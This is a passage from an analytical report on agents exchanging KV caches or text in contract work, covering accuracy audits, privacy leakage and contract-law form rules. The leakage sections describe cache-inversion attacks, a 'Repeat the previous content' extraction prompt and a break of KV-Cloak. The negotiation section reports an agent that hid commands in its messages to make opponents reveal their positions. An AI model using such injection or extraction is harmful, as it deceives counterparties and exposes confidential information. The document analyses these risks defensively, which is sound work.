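| Averaged caches (Khare) | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 90.2% | 91.7% | 1.5 times faster |
| Averaged caches (Khare) | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 92.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 times faster |

The rows don't form a ranking. Liu declines to rank published results because they differ in models, hardware, input length, text baselines and definitions of delay. For example, Khare's text baseline is a one-sentence hint, while the text agents that Zou and colleagues tested write out their reasoning at length, so replacing their text can save much more time.

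The measured speed gain depends on how delay is defined. With Khare's averaged caches, the receiver produced the first token of its answer 12.2 times sooner than with text, but completed the answer only 1.5 times sooner because it still had to write it. The second figure is the relevant one for an agent drafting a whole clause.

The latent channel is faster than text in all five rows that compare their times, and its accuracy is close to text's or a few points higher in all six rows. That is a real advantage if the results hold up, but accuracy doesn't show what the receiver got from the message.

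### The July 2026 audit

A latent message could help for reasons unrelated to what the sender found out. It may give the receiver more computation to work with, or resemble a worked example. In July 2026, Huixiang Zhang and Mahzabeen Emu tested this for LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. They kept the final agent's prompt, weights and settings the same and changed only the cache that it received from the agents before it. The receiver got one of the following:

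- no message;
- the message that the senders produced for the problem at hand;
- a message of similar length that the senders produced for a different problem in the same test;
- a message about the problem at hand that the receiver produced itself, with the same amount of computation.

For the different-problem condition, they averaged the results of four messages per problem. They defined five measures:

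| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message with whether the sender's own answer was right, to see if the message encodes this |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the right message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the right message and with one from a different problem |
| Content-attributable gain | The receiver's accuracy with the right message and with one from a different problem |
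| Self-substitution gap | The receiver's accuracy with the right message and with its own |

Accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

effect of the right message = effect of a different problem's message + content-attributable gain

Zhang and Emu tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with 40 latent steps on MATH-500 (competition maths), GSM8K (school maths) and ARC-Challenge. All effects here are in percentage points, relative to sending no message.

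| Test and model | Problems | Right message | Different problem's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

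On 60 problems, a gain of 15 points means nine more correct answers. The 4B model still got five of those nine on average when the messages were about the wrong problem, so the right content accounts for the other four. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the right content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the effect could be almost nothing or most of the gain. The 8B model kept nearly the whole gain with the wrong message, and its interval for the same effect includes zero.

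School maths gave a different pattern. The overall effect on the 4B model was close to zero because two opposing effects nearly cancelled out. A message from a different problem lowered its score by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17. Both intervals exclude zero, and a company that looked only at the total would miss both effects. Zou and colleagues had reported 88.2% for LatentMAS on this test and 82.4% for a single 4B model, which suggests a substantial benefit. Zhang and Emu's comparison is stricter because it removes the message from the final agent instead of switching to a different system, though they used only 100 of the problems.

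The self-substitution gap is the difference between a receiving model's score with the senders' message and its score with its own, and it can be used to test whether the buyer needs a second agent. On school maths, the 4B model scored 2 points higher with its own message, although the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the 4B model scored 6.67 points higher with the senders' message, again with an interval that includes zero, and the 8B model scored 10 points higher with the senders' message, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00.

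The 8B result is odd given the earlier one. The senders' messages helped and the receiver's own message was no better than no message, yet it hardly mattered which problem the senders had worked on. This may be because the senders' caches include their role instructions, which are the same for every problem.

Fu and colleagues found a related effect in a single model. They gave the model worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the question's. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model was never given the examples. Earlier text changes how a model represents later text, so a cache from another maths problem could plausibly help with this one.

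Zhang and Emu also measured how far each message shifted the probabilities for the receiver's first token. The shifts varied by several orders of magnitude between runs and didn't predict accuracy. Some messages changed the first token's probabilities a lot without improving the answers, while on MATH-500 accuracy rose even in runs where the probabilities barely moved.

The audit shows that a higher score doesn't prove that one agent passed useful information to another. The right content did help the 4B model on both maths tests, so the audit doesn't show that latent messages are empty. It also doesn't show that text is better, because Zhang and Emu didn't swap text messages between problems, and a text message about the wrong problem might also keep part of its benefit. They examined a single method on at most 100 problems per test, with one run per problem on MATH-500. They set a margin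 of one point either way for calling an effect negligible, and every interval they plotted for the two maths tests was too wide to fit inside it.

To write the late-delivery clause, the drafting agent needs the specific rate that the price agent found. A general improvement in reasoning, though useful on an exam, would not supply it. If the system loaded the cache from another supplier's file by mistake, the clause might read just as well but contain the wrong rate. In a text message, the other supplier's name would probably reveal the error.

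### Legal tasks

The main results of these six experiments don't include separate scores for contract review, legal reasoning or long legal documents. The general-knowledge tests contain some law questions, but the headline scores combine them with every other subject, and choosing one of four answers is very different from drafting a clause. Fu and colleagues' long-document test is closer in length to a contract, but it used models with about half a billion parameters, and the receiver scored 30.7, so it was still wrong most of the time.

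A company that wants to use the channel would therefore need its own test, and the audit is a good template. The buyer could take 200 old agreements for which it knows the right penalty, period and cap, and have the price agent pass its findings to the drafting agent once as text and once as a cache. It would then repeat the cache run with caches from the wrong agreements. If the drafting agent gets as many figures right with the wrong caches, it isn't using the message. The text run should have the same time limit and as much tuning as the cache run, or the comparison will have the same problem as the HotpotQA result.

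### Conditions for using the channel

The company needs access to the model's internals. Du and colleagues list this requirement among their method's limitations because closed models don't expose hidden states through their vendors' interfaces. A law firm that runs an open model on its own servers can extract them, but a firm that rents a closed model would depend on the vendor to build the channel.

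The models also have to be compatible, which is easiest to ensure by using the same version of the same model for every agent. Learned translators can connect different models, but each ordered pair needs its own, so the number of translators grows quickly. Five models require 5 × 4 = 20 translators, and replacing one model means retraining eight of them. Liu warns that models of the same shape can still differ internally after fine-tuning, and that a reused cache may contain the wrong positions for the receiver's text. These errors may not cause a visible failure, so Liu recommends that a system check what it receives, stop if a message is missing or malformed, and be able to fall back on text.

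Latent messages are useful between steps that follow each other directly. The price agent can pass a cache to the drafting agent if the drafting agent starts work at once. If a purchasing manager has to approve the price range in between, the price agent must write the range out in text anyway.

Finally, the chain has to end in something people can read. In LatentMAS the last agent always writes text, so the buyer would get its clause in ordinary prose. But the clause wouldn't show where "10.5%" came from, and translating the latent steps back into words is a separate task that has its own errors. The buyer can rely less on that translation by having the drafting agent list the past agreement and clause each figure is based on. A person can then check the figure against the agreement without decoding what passed between the agents.

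## Choosing a channel between opposing parties' agents

Once the buyer's drafting agent has written its clause, a negotiating agent has to present it to the seller. By then the buyer's system has read old contracts, a note from the purchasing manager setting a limit of $215,000 for the order, and a memo in which the company's lawyer warns that a court might treat the 55% cap as a penalty. If the opening offer is $185,000, a text message gives the seller's agent that number, while a KV cache passed on as in LatentMAS also gives it the note and the memo.

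This completeness helps within one company, but between opponents it could cost the buyer up to $30,000, the difference between its opening offer and its limit.

### Reading the text back out of a cache

Software can recover the purchasing manager's note from the numbers in a cache, even though a lawyer couldn't read it there. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model, different inputs almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. It also gives a method for recovering the exact text from the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. Each state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the method tries vocabulary entries in the first position until the computed state matches the leaked one, keeps that token, and moves to the second position.

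Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method to future work. A latent message of a few states may therefore be harder to read than a full set. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports exact recovery of up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts from a full set of last-layer states in GPT-2, a small older model. Interlat also sends last-layer states.

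Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tested a similar token-by-token search on KV caches, using 1,000 real chatbot conversations and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the attacker had the same model and had studied how its caches usually vary, the text recovered from just one layer of the cache scored at least 0.98 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. They also loaded the cache and added the instruction "Repeat the previous content". This method scored only 0.58 on average, but it takes no skill, and the seller's agent would be loading the cache anyway.

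The search failed when the attacker used an unrelated model, with similarity below 0.1. This doesn't help the buyer much, because the seller's agent can use the cache only if it has a translator or runs the same model, and with the same model it has what the search requires. Translation doesn't hide the text either. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) translated caches of 500 synthetic private records, such as medical intake forms and bank disputes, from one model to another. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend on little besides the token itself, so an attacker can list them for the whole vocabulary and look up each cache entry in that list. With one of the translators, this recovered all ten private fields in every record.

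Filtering reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. In *LCGuard*, Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained a filter to remove private inputs from a cache while a second model tried to reconstruct them. In their main tests, attacks succeeded 76% to 90% of the time on raw caches and 20% to 31% of the time on filtered ones, with some loss of helpfulness. A chance of about one in four of revealing the price limit is still too high for a negotiation.

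Luo and colleagues proposed a different protection, KV-Cloak, which disguises stored caches with secret transformations and shuffles the rows of each block into a new random order. A block of 16 rows has about 21 trillion possible orders. In November 2026, Yi, Cheng and colleagues, in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak by submitting a prompt that repeats one token. This makes all the rows identical, so shuffling changes only the position of a marker, leaving 16 possibilities instead of 21 trillion. From these they worked out the reused secrets and recovered every token in other users' blocks, though not the order of the tokens. They recommend proper encryption instead. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a cache, but the seller's agent has to decrypt the cache to use it.

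The buyer could avoid the leak by giving only the outgoing message to a fresh copy of the model and sending the resulting cache. This cache contains no more information than the text, but it saves the seller's agent only the work of reading the text. Over the Wi-Fi link considered earlier, sending the cache would take about as long as reading the text on the laptop Zhang timed.

The seller would also have to trust that the cache matches the text. An opponent's cache can carry hidden instructions, and *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites earlier work showing that inspecting the visible text is not enough to catch them. For the exchange to work, each side would have to disclose which model it runs, and the other side could then rehearse the negotiation against a copy.

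### Confidentiality and inadvertent disclosure

Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their own, requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent the inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of information about a client's case. The official comment lists factors such as the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure without further safeguards, and the cost of those safeguards. On those factors, sending a raw cache would be hard to defend, because the lawyer's memo is highly sensitive and researchers have published several ways of recovering it. Sending text instead would add about 12.5 minutes over the 100 messages assumed earlier.

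The memo is also privileged, so the buyer can normally refuse to show it to a court or an opponent. Voluntarily giving it to the seller usually waives that protection. Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) makes an exception for inadvertent disclosures if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. But the exception covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. For a disclosure during contract talks, courts apply their own waiver rules, which vary. The buyer could argue that it meant to disclose only the offer. The seller would answer that the buyer sent the cache on purpose and should have known what was in it.

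Under Model Rule 4.4(b), a lawyer who receives a document and knows, or should know, that the other side sent it by mistake must promptly notify them. The comment extends this to embedded data "subject to being read or put into readable form", which seems to cover a cache. But the duty depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If the seller's agent never quotes the memo and just holds out longer on the cap, the lawyers on both sides may never find out.

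### Leaks through prose and through offers

Text messages also leak, because agents disclose private information in them. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested this in simulated negotiations where each agent held private information. GPT-4 fully disclosed 11.0% of it and partly disclosed or hinted at another 48.8%. Explicit instructions to keep the information private reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude 4.1 Opus and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Current models may do better, but a company shouldn't rely on instructions alone to prevent leaks.

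Text gives the company a chance to catch the leak. A simple program can block any outgoing message that contains "215,000", and a person can read the rest for hints the program could miss, such as "we have some room on price". It is safer still to keep the memo from the negotiating agent, so that the agent can't repeat it, and to put the price limit in a separate program that refuses any offer above it.

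Structured messages can also prevent one party from asking the other's agent for confidential information. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of agents' loyalty, includes a car sale in which the seller's agent must keep its $12,000 minimum secret when the buyer asks for the lowest price it would accept. If the agents can exchange only prices, quantities and dates, the buyer cannot ask that question.

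The offers themselves still give something away. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an opponent can infer a private budget from the pattern of offers. Suppose the buyer's agent closes half the remaining gap to its limit in each round:

$185,000 → $200,000 → $207,500 → $211,250

The buyer's offers rise by $15,000, $7,500 and then $3,750. If the increases keep halving, the offers approach $215,000, so the seller can work out the buyer's limit exactly after the fourth offer. The paper's remedy is to add calibrated randomness to the offers. This applies to any channel, since a negotiator has to make offers in all of them.

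### What EDI left in prose

Companies have exchanged structured messages for decades. In electronic data interchange (EDI), a buyer's computer sends a purchase order straight to the seller's in a standard format. In the American X12 standard, an order for ten machines would contain lines like these:

```
BEG*00*SA*4471**20270115~
PO1*1*10*EA*20000**VP*MX40~
DTM*002*20270601~
```

The first line is a new order, number 4471, dated 15 January 2027. The second is for 10 units of the seller's part MX40 at $20,000 each, and the third is the requested delivery date, 1 June.

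The companies agree beforehand that electronic orders are binding, because nothing in these lines establishes it. That trading partner agreement is written in prose. The American Bar Association published a model version with *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange*, a report by Fry, Boss and colleagues. Boeing's *Electronic Data Interchange Partner Agreement* (2011) has two stated purposes: replacing paper documents with data in agreed formats, and ensuring that being electronic does not make the resulting transactions invalid.

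A typical clause, collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Documents; Standards Clause in Contracts*, lists the message types that count as documents. Any other data has no effect between the parties "unless justifiably relied upon by the receiving party". A similar clause would be useful for agents, which may exchange a lot of tentative prose before they make an offer. Under that exception, a careless message could still have consequences if the other side reasonably acts on it.

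The technical details go in a separate document. The North American Energy Standards Board, which sets standards for the gas and electricity trade, explains in *Trading Partner Agreement & Trading Partner Worksheet* that these details change often, and that keeping them in a worksheet lets a department other than legal sign the changes. The agreement and worksheet together make up the parties' understanding. Model agreements continued in Europe when formats changed. Schmandt's *The European Union Model Interoperability Agreement for Electronic Business Documents* describes one that a European standards body approved in 2012 for electronic invoices and other documents in newer formats.

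EDI supports the case for machine channels because it lets machines handle binding transactions without prose in every message. But it works because people have already agreed in prose what each message means and what legal effect it has. The field `per_days: 2` had no such agreed definition, so the dispute over the ninth day remained open. A written definition such as "the penalty accrues in proportion to the days of delay" would have made $94,500 the only possible penalty. X12 also has a place for a price but not for an argument about why it is too high, so EDI suits routine orders better than negotiation.

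### Agreeing on messages: A2A and Agora

EDI partners set up their connection in advance, but agents from different companies need a way to find each other and start work. The A2A protocol provides one. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), Google launched it in April 2025 with over 50 partners and handed its governance to the Linux Foundation that June.

Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to authenticate. The buyer's agent reads the seller's card and sends a message, such as a request for a quote. As *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains, the seller's agent can reply at once or open a numbered task that both sides can track. *LAP* (2026), which adapts A2A for laboratory instruments, lists eight task states: submitted, working, input required, authentication required, completed, failed, canceled and rejected.

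None of these states means the parties have a deal. "Completed" may mean only that the seller's agent has finished preparing its quote, and "rejected" may mean only that the agent declined the task, not that it refused the buyer's offer. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes A2A as built for delegating tasks, and contrasts it with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) adds alternating offers on top of A2A. Two companies that negotiate over A2A need a similar way to mark offers and acceptances, or they may later disagree about whether a message was an acceptance.

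A2A does suit opponents in one respect that a cache handover does not. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) notes that agents can cooperate through A2A without exposing their memory or internal logic. An A2A message can also have several parts, so it can include both an offer in fields and a paragraph of explanation.

A2A does not specify when agents should use fields and when they should use prose. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule based on frequency. In the paper's system, Agora, agents begin in ordinary language. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they agree on a format and record it in a plain-text protocol document. Each agent then writes a small program to handle such messages without calling a language model. If the program fails or an unusual request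 arrives, the agents go back to prose.

Every message identifies its protocol document by a content hash, a short string computed from the file. The hash changes if the file changes, so both sides can check that they are using the same definitions.

In a demonstration with two agents, one repeatedly asked the other for weather forecasts. An exchange in prose cost 2.0 cents on average, while agreeing on a format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, so the format paid for itself by the third request. Marro and colleagues then ran 1,000 requests, such as booking hotels and ordering food, through a network of 100 agents. The network cost $36.23 to run in prose, 4.7 times the $7.67 it cost with Agora. Agora saves money because an agreed routine removes the model from most exchanges, whereas a latent channel makes the models' messages cheaper. That reason should still hold, although the tests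 used 2024 models and prices and none of the tasks involved a contract.

Agora's agents settle their formats without human supervision. That is fine for weather data, but in a sale the definition of "delivery date" can determine who owes whom $94,500, so somebody at each company should approve it. If a lawyer charges $300 to review a protocol document, the review would pay for itself after about 10,500 requests, given Agora's saving of about 2.9 cents per request. For frequent purchases, that may take a few months. For a single supply agreement, the saving in computing is negligible, so the reason to use fields is precision.

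### How agents negotiate now

Companies mostly use negotiating agents for purchases that nobody had time to negotiate before. Walmart began using software from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't handle individually. The head of Lio, which sells purchasing agents, also said in an October 2026 interview, reported by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, that large companies used to ignore purchases below $50,000. By the vendor's account, a person at first approves every move that Lio's agent proposes, but as customers come to trust the agent, they let it negotiate alone on purchases of tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lio says it always keeps specialists involved in the largest long-term contracts.

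PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that companies must decide how much authority to give AI agents that negotiate for them. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before sending its own agents to negotiate, is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

Contract language is harder for agents to negotiate than price. In November 2023, the legal software company Luminance demonstrated agents negotiating a non-disclosure agreement between itself and a client, proSapient. People were needed only to sign it. The agents exchanged edits to the clauses, so anyone could read the negotiation. But Luminance's software acted for both sides and Luminance was a party to the agreement, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how such agents would perform against a determined opponent.

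Researchers have tested both prose and structured offers on a larger scale. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a contest that has run since 2010 and drawn over 850 participants. In its supply-chain league, agents buy raw materials and sell finished goods through several negotiations at once. The agents exchange offers over defined issues, so they can bargain without prose as long as people have already decided which issues are negotiable.

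*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment with agents negotiating in prose. For the experiment, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers then scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

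Warm agents reached agreement significantly more often. They also earned more points in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues. In the deals they reached, though, warm agents got less, while dominant agents got more. The best all-round agent, which reached a deal 81% of the time, prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and included safeguards to keep the plan from its opponent.

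This is some of the best evidence for using prose between agents, since an agent that can send only a price can't express thanks or explain a concession. However, it shows only how one language model responds to courtesy from copies of itself. A program that only compares numbers would not respond to courtesy.

The experiment also showed a danger of letting agents negotiate in prose. The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then objected to any offer worse than what they had revealed. Opponents rated it in the bottom 4% of all agents, but by then it had the information. Such an attack is much harder through a field that accepts only a number.

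### Fields and prose in the supply deal

The buyer and seller can use each channel for what it does well:

| Matter | How it crosses to the other side |
|---|---|
| Quantity, price and delivery date | Fields |
| Late-delivery rate, period and cap | Fields, with written definitions |
| What counts as "reasonable efforts" | Prose |
| Reasons for a proposed change | Prose |
| Price limit and lawyer's memo | Not sent |

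The buyer's second offer might look like this:

```
offer:
  number: 2
  quantity: 10
  unit_price_usd: 20000
  deliver_by: 2027-06-01
  definitions: (content hash of the agreed definitions)
```

The seller's software can check this against its stock and its minimum price. If it accepts, both sides know that the price is $200,000.

"Reasonable efforts" is different because the parties can agree to the term without agreeing on what it requires. Suppose the buyer wants force majeure to excuse the seller from the late-delivery penalty only if the seller first made reasonable efforts to deliver. The agents could record this as `reasonable_efforts: yes`, and both could accept it. But the seller might take it to mean waiting for a closed port to reopen, while the buyer might expect the seller to send the machines by air. Changing the term to "best efforts" wouldn't settle the matter, because courts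 disagree about whether that requires more than "reasonable efforts".

In prose, the buyer's agent can ask what the seller would do if the port closed. Suppose the seller's agent answers that flying ten machines would cost about $40,000, a fifth of the price, and that it would pay up to $15,000 of this. The buyer's agent accepts, provided that the buyer may pay the rest and insist on air freight. The discussion has now produced something that fits in a field:

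```
seller_air_freight_max_usd: 15000
```

The clause should also keep the general phrase "reasonable efforts", because the agents have dealt with only one event. The field sets how much the seller must pay towards air freight if the port closes in May. But if a fire at a subcontractor stops production, the companies will have to work out what "reasonable efforts" requires from the words of the clause and whatever their agents wrote about it.

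## Checking what contract law requires of a contract's form

Once the two agents have settled the price, the delivery date and the late-delivery term, the companies need a contract, but many contracts don't have to be written down. The English Sale of Goods Act 1979 lets a buyer and seller make a contract in writing, by word of mouth or by conduct. The UN convention on international sales of goods doesn't require writing either, although countries can opt out of that rule. Under these rules, two managers can bind their companies in a phone call, so a contract isn't invalid merely because there is nothing to read.

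### Contracts in computer code

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial laws for countries to enact. Under Article 6 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because its terms are in computer code. Article 5 gives the same protection to contracts that automated systems form without any person reviewing them. The UN Information Service (2024) lists machine-to-machine transactions among the law's intended uses.

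The Commission adopted the text by consensus in July 2024. That December the General Assembly passed a resolution without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), recommending it to all countries. But a model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The newest model law covered by the status overview that UNCITRAL (2026) issued in September dates from 2022, so the overview records no enactments of this one. The Commonwealth has published its own template, which should make it easier for member countries to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, few companies could rely on Article 6 in court.

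The official guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law also shows how little Article 6 settles. According to the guide, code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere, and the article doesn't apply to such code. The Accord Project's late-delivery program, which runs alongside a prose clause, seems to be an example. When the code contains the terms, Article 6 doesn't change the rules of evidence and interpretation. Legal scholars had asked how courts could interpret terms that people can't read without special expertise, and the drafters left that problem to the courts.

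Article 6 probably doesn't cover a KV cache. UNCITRAL describes code as machine-readable instructions that an automated system can execute, but a cache is data that a model uses to compute its next token. A cache's legal effect would have to rest on an older, broader rule in UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, under which information doesn't lose its legal effect solely because it is electronic.

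A contract made by phone leaves no document, but the two people who made it can testify about what they agreed. If two agents agree in latent messages, no person ever understood the terms, and the managers can testify only about the instructions they gave. A contract that exists only in internal model states could therefore be valid but harder to prove than an oral contract between people.

### When the law requires writing

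Suppose both companies are American. Every US state except Louisiana has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on sales, which normally require written evidence of a contract to sell goods for $500 or more. The ten machines cost $200,000, so this requirement applies. If the seller backs out before delivery, the buyer can enforce the deal only with a writing that the seller signed and that indicates the parties made a contract.

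The writing can be short. It has to state a quantity, and a court won't enforce the contract beyond that quantity, but it can omit the price and the late-delivery term. "Ten MX40 machines, sold to the buyer", with the seller's signature, would probably be enough. The requirement also doesn't apply to goods that the buyer has received and accepted, so it wouldn't matter in the lawsuit over the nine-day delay. This rule alone would let the companies sign one readable line and keep everything else in machine form.

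They also have to know whether an electronic file counts as writing. Under Article 6 of the 1996 Model Law, which legislatures in over 90 countries had enacted by 2024, it does if the information is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". The guide in UNCITRAL (1999) lists eleven reasons why national laws require writing, including to make a document legible to everyone and to help people understand what they are committing themselves to. The drafters required only that someone can reproduce the information and read it, not that an electronic file serve all eleven purposes.

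Both sides of the argument about machine channels can find support in the guide's explanation of the two main words:

- "Accessible" implies that the information should be "readable and interpretable", and that any software needed to read it should be kept.
- "Usable" covers processing by computers as well as use by people.

The drafters also considered "readability" and "intelligibility" but rejected them as possibly too subjective. The guide adds computers to the possible users without removing people, and in 1996 the typical machine message was an EDI order, which anyone with the standard's manual can decode. A company that wants its contract in machine form could argue that a file is usable if its software can use it, but applying the guide to a file that no person can read by any means would be a stretch.

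The companies probably can't avoid the test by agreeing that a cache counts as writing. In a note on merging its electronic commerce texts, UNCITRAL (2026) says that these texts generally don't let parties vary the rules on form, especially where public policy is involved. The draft in that note keeps both the 1996 writing test and the 2024 rule on computer code, so a contract in code would still have to be accessible wherever another law requires writing.

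#### UETA and E-SIGN

In the United States, the main state law on electronic contracts is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Under the act, an electronic record satisfies a legal requirement for writing. The Texas Legislature's version defines a record as information that is stored in a medium and "retrievable in perceivable form", and it defines information to include codes, computer programs and databases. A contract written in code could therefore count as a record in Texas even without the 2024 Model Law.

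Information can be "perceivable" even if a person can't read the stored object directly. The federal E-SIGN law uses the same phrase, and according to a note from the Wisconsin Legislature, it probably covers information on a computer disk or in a voicemail recording. The best legal argument for a stored KV cache starts from the disk, which can't be read without a computer. A cache needs both a computer and a model, but the statute doesn't limit how much equipment retrieval may take.

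The U.S. Congress' *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN) adds a retention rule that is harder for a cache to satisfy. Where a law requires a contract to be in writing, a court may refuse to enforce an electronic version that isn't "capable of being retained and accurately reproduced for later reference". Everyone entitled to keep the contract must be able to retain and reproduce it, so a working copy for the buyer alone isn't enough. A state can displace this rule by enacting UETA in its official form, but New York, whose law parties choose for many commercial contracts, has never enacted UETA. Even where UETA applies, its own retention rule requires a stored record to accurately reflect the original and remain accessible.

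### Terms that people must understand or notice

Consumers get more protection. If the seller sold one of its machines to a private buyer in the European Union, a 1993 directive on unfair terms would require any written terms to be in plain, intelligible language. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Kásler* (2014), a case about a Hungarian mortgage in a foreign currency. The lender used one exchange rate to calculate the loan and another to calculate the repayments. The court held that borrowers had to be able to work out what the term would cost them, so correct grammar alone was not enough.

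The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires written terms to be legible as well as plain and intelligible. Under both laws, a court reads an ambiguous term in the consumer's favour. The prose clause allows three results for the ninth day, and a consumer who had bought the machines would get the highest, $105,000.

Neither code nor a table of fields would meet these duties alone, but code could help a trader meet them. A consumer would probably learn more about the cost from a web page that runs the late-delivery formula and displays "nine days late: $94,500" next to the clause than from the clause alone.

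These rules don't protect companies, but American companies must still make some terms conspicuous in their contracts with each other. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller that wants to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability (roughly, a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use) must mention merchantability. If the exclusion is in writing, it must also be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person on the other side ought to have noticed it. Sellers usually put it in capital letters.

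Capital letters don't make a term easier to notice for a program that reads only fields, so the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) of 1999 added a second test for conspicuousness. A term meant for an electronic agent is conspicuous if its form would let a "reasonably configured" agent take it into account, or react to it, without a person reviewing the record. A field such as `merchantability_warranty: excluded` would pass. A sentence deep in a long document might well have failed in 1999, but an agent built on a language model can read that sentence, so prose may now pass too.

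UCITA contains the clearest example of a form rule written for machines, but the act has had little effect. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and it covers software and other computer information, not factory equipment. A seller that followed its test in the supply deal would still have to make the exclusion conspicuous to people.

### Four versions of the supply agreement

The companies could keep the agreement as prose, as structured data like the six fields for late delivery, as source code, or as a KV cache. The table applies each test to these four versions. Some answers are predictions, particularly for the cache, because the drafters of these rules weren't thinking of internal model states.

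| Test | Prose | Structured data | Source code | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid where no writing is needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but hard to prove |
| Protected as computer code (2024 Model Law) | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Probably not |
| Accessible and usable later (1996 Model Law) | Yes | Yes, with the definitions | Yes, with the right software | Only with the model |
| Retrievable in perceivable form (UETA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable, with the model |
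| All parties can keep and reproduce it (E-SIGN) | Yes | Yes, with the definitions | Yes | Doubtful |
| Plain and intelligible to consumers (EU and UK) | If well drafted | Not alone | No | No |
| Conspicuous to a person (Uniform Commercial Code) | If it stands out | If software displays it prominently | Unlikely | No |
| Conspicuous to an electronic agent (UCITA) | Probably | Yes, if it has a field | If the agent can analyse it | Only with the same model |

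Structured data passes most of the tests, but only if the companies keep the definitions as well as the fields. The agents' offer includes the definitions only as a content hash, and nobody can reconstruct them from it. If both companies lost the definitions file, people could still read `per_days: 2`, but its meaning would again be open to dispute.

Source code needs other software to run, and the version of that software can change the result. The late-delivery program calculates the number of periods as `days_late / 2`. In current versions of the programming language Python, 9 / 2 is 4.5, which produces the penalty of $94,500. In Python 2, which its developers stopped supporting in 2020, dividing one whole number by another discards the fraction, so the answer is 4 and the penalty is $84,000, the amount the seller is offering. The two companies could hold identical copies of the code and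 still disagree about the result unless the contract also specified the version of the language.

A programmer can find that problem by reading the line. With the cache, the difficulty starts with getting any words out of it.

### When the model retires before the contract ends

Suppose the companies sign in January 2027 and the machines are due on 1 June. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the buyer normally has four years from the breach to sue, so a court may need to know the terms as late as June 2031. A rented model may not last that long. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and retired it in July 2025. If a model released on the day of signing lasted as long, it would be retired in January 2029, more than two years before the deadline.

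The parties can't keep a model that they only rent, so they would need the vendor to preserve it or deposit a copy with a third party. An open model is much easier to keep. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion numbers at 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes, and the contract's cache adds 1.3 gigabytes. Each company could store the model, the cache and the program that runs the model on an ordinary drive. This would follow the 1996 guide's advice to keep the necessary software, so the model's retirement alone isn't a decisive objection to using a cache.

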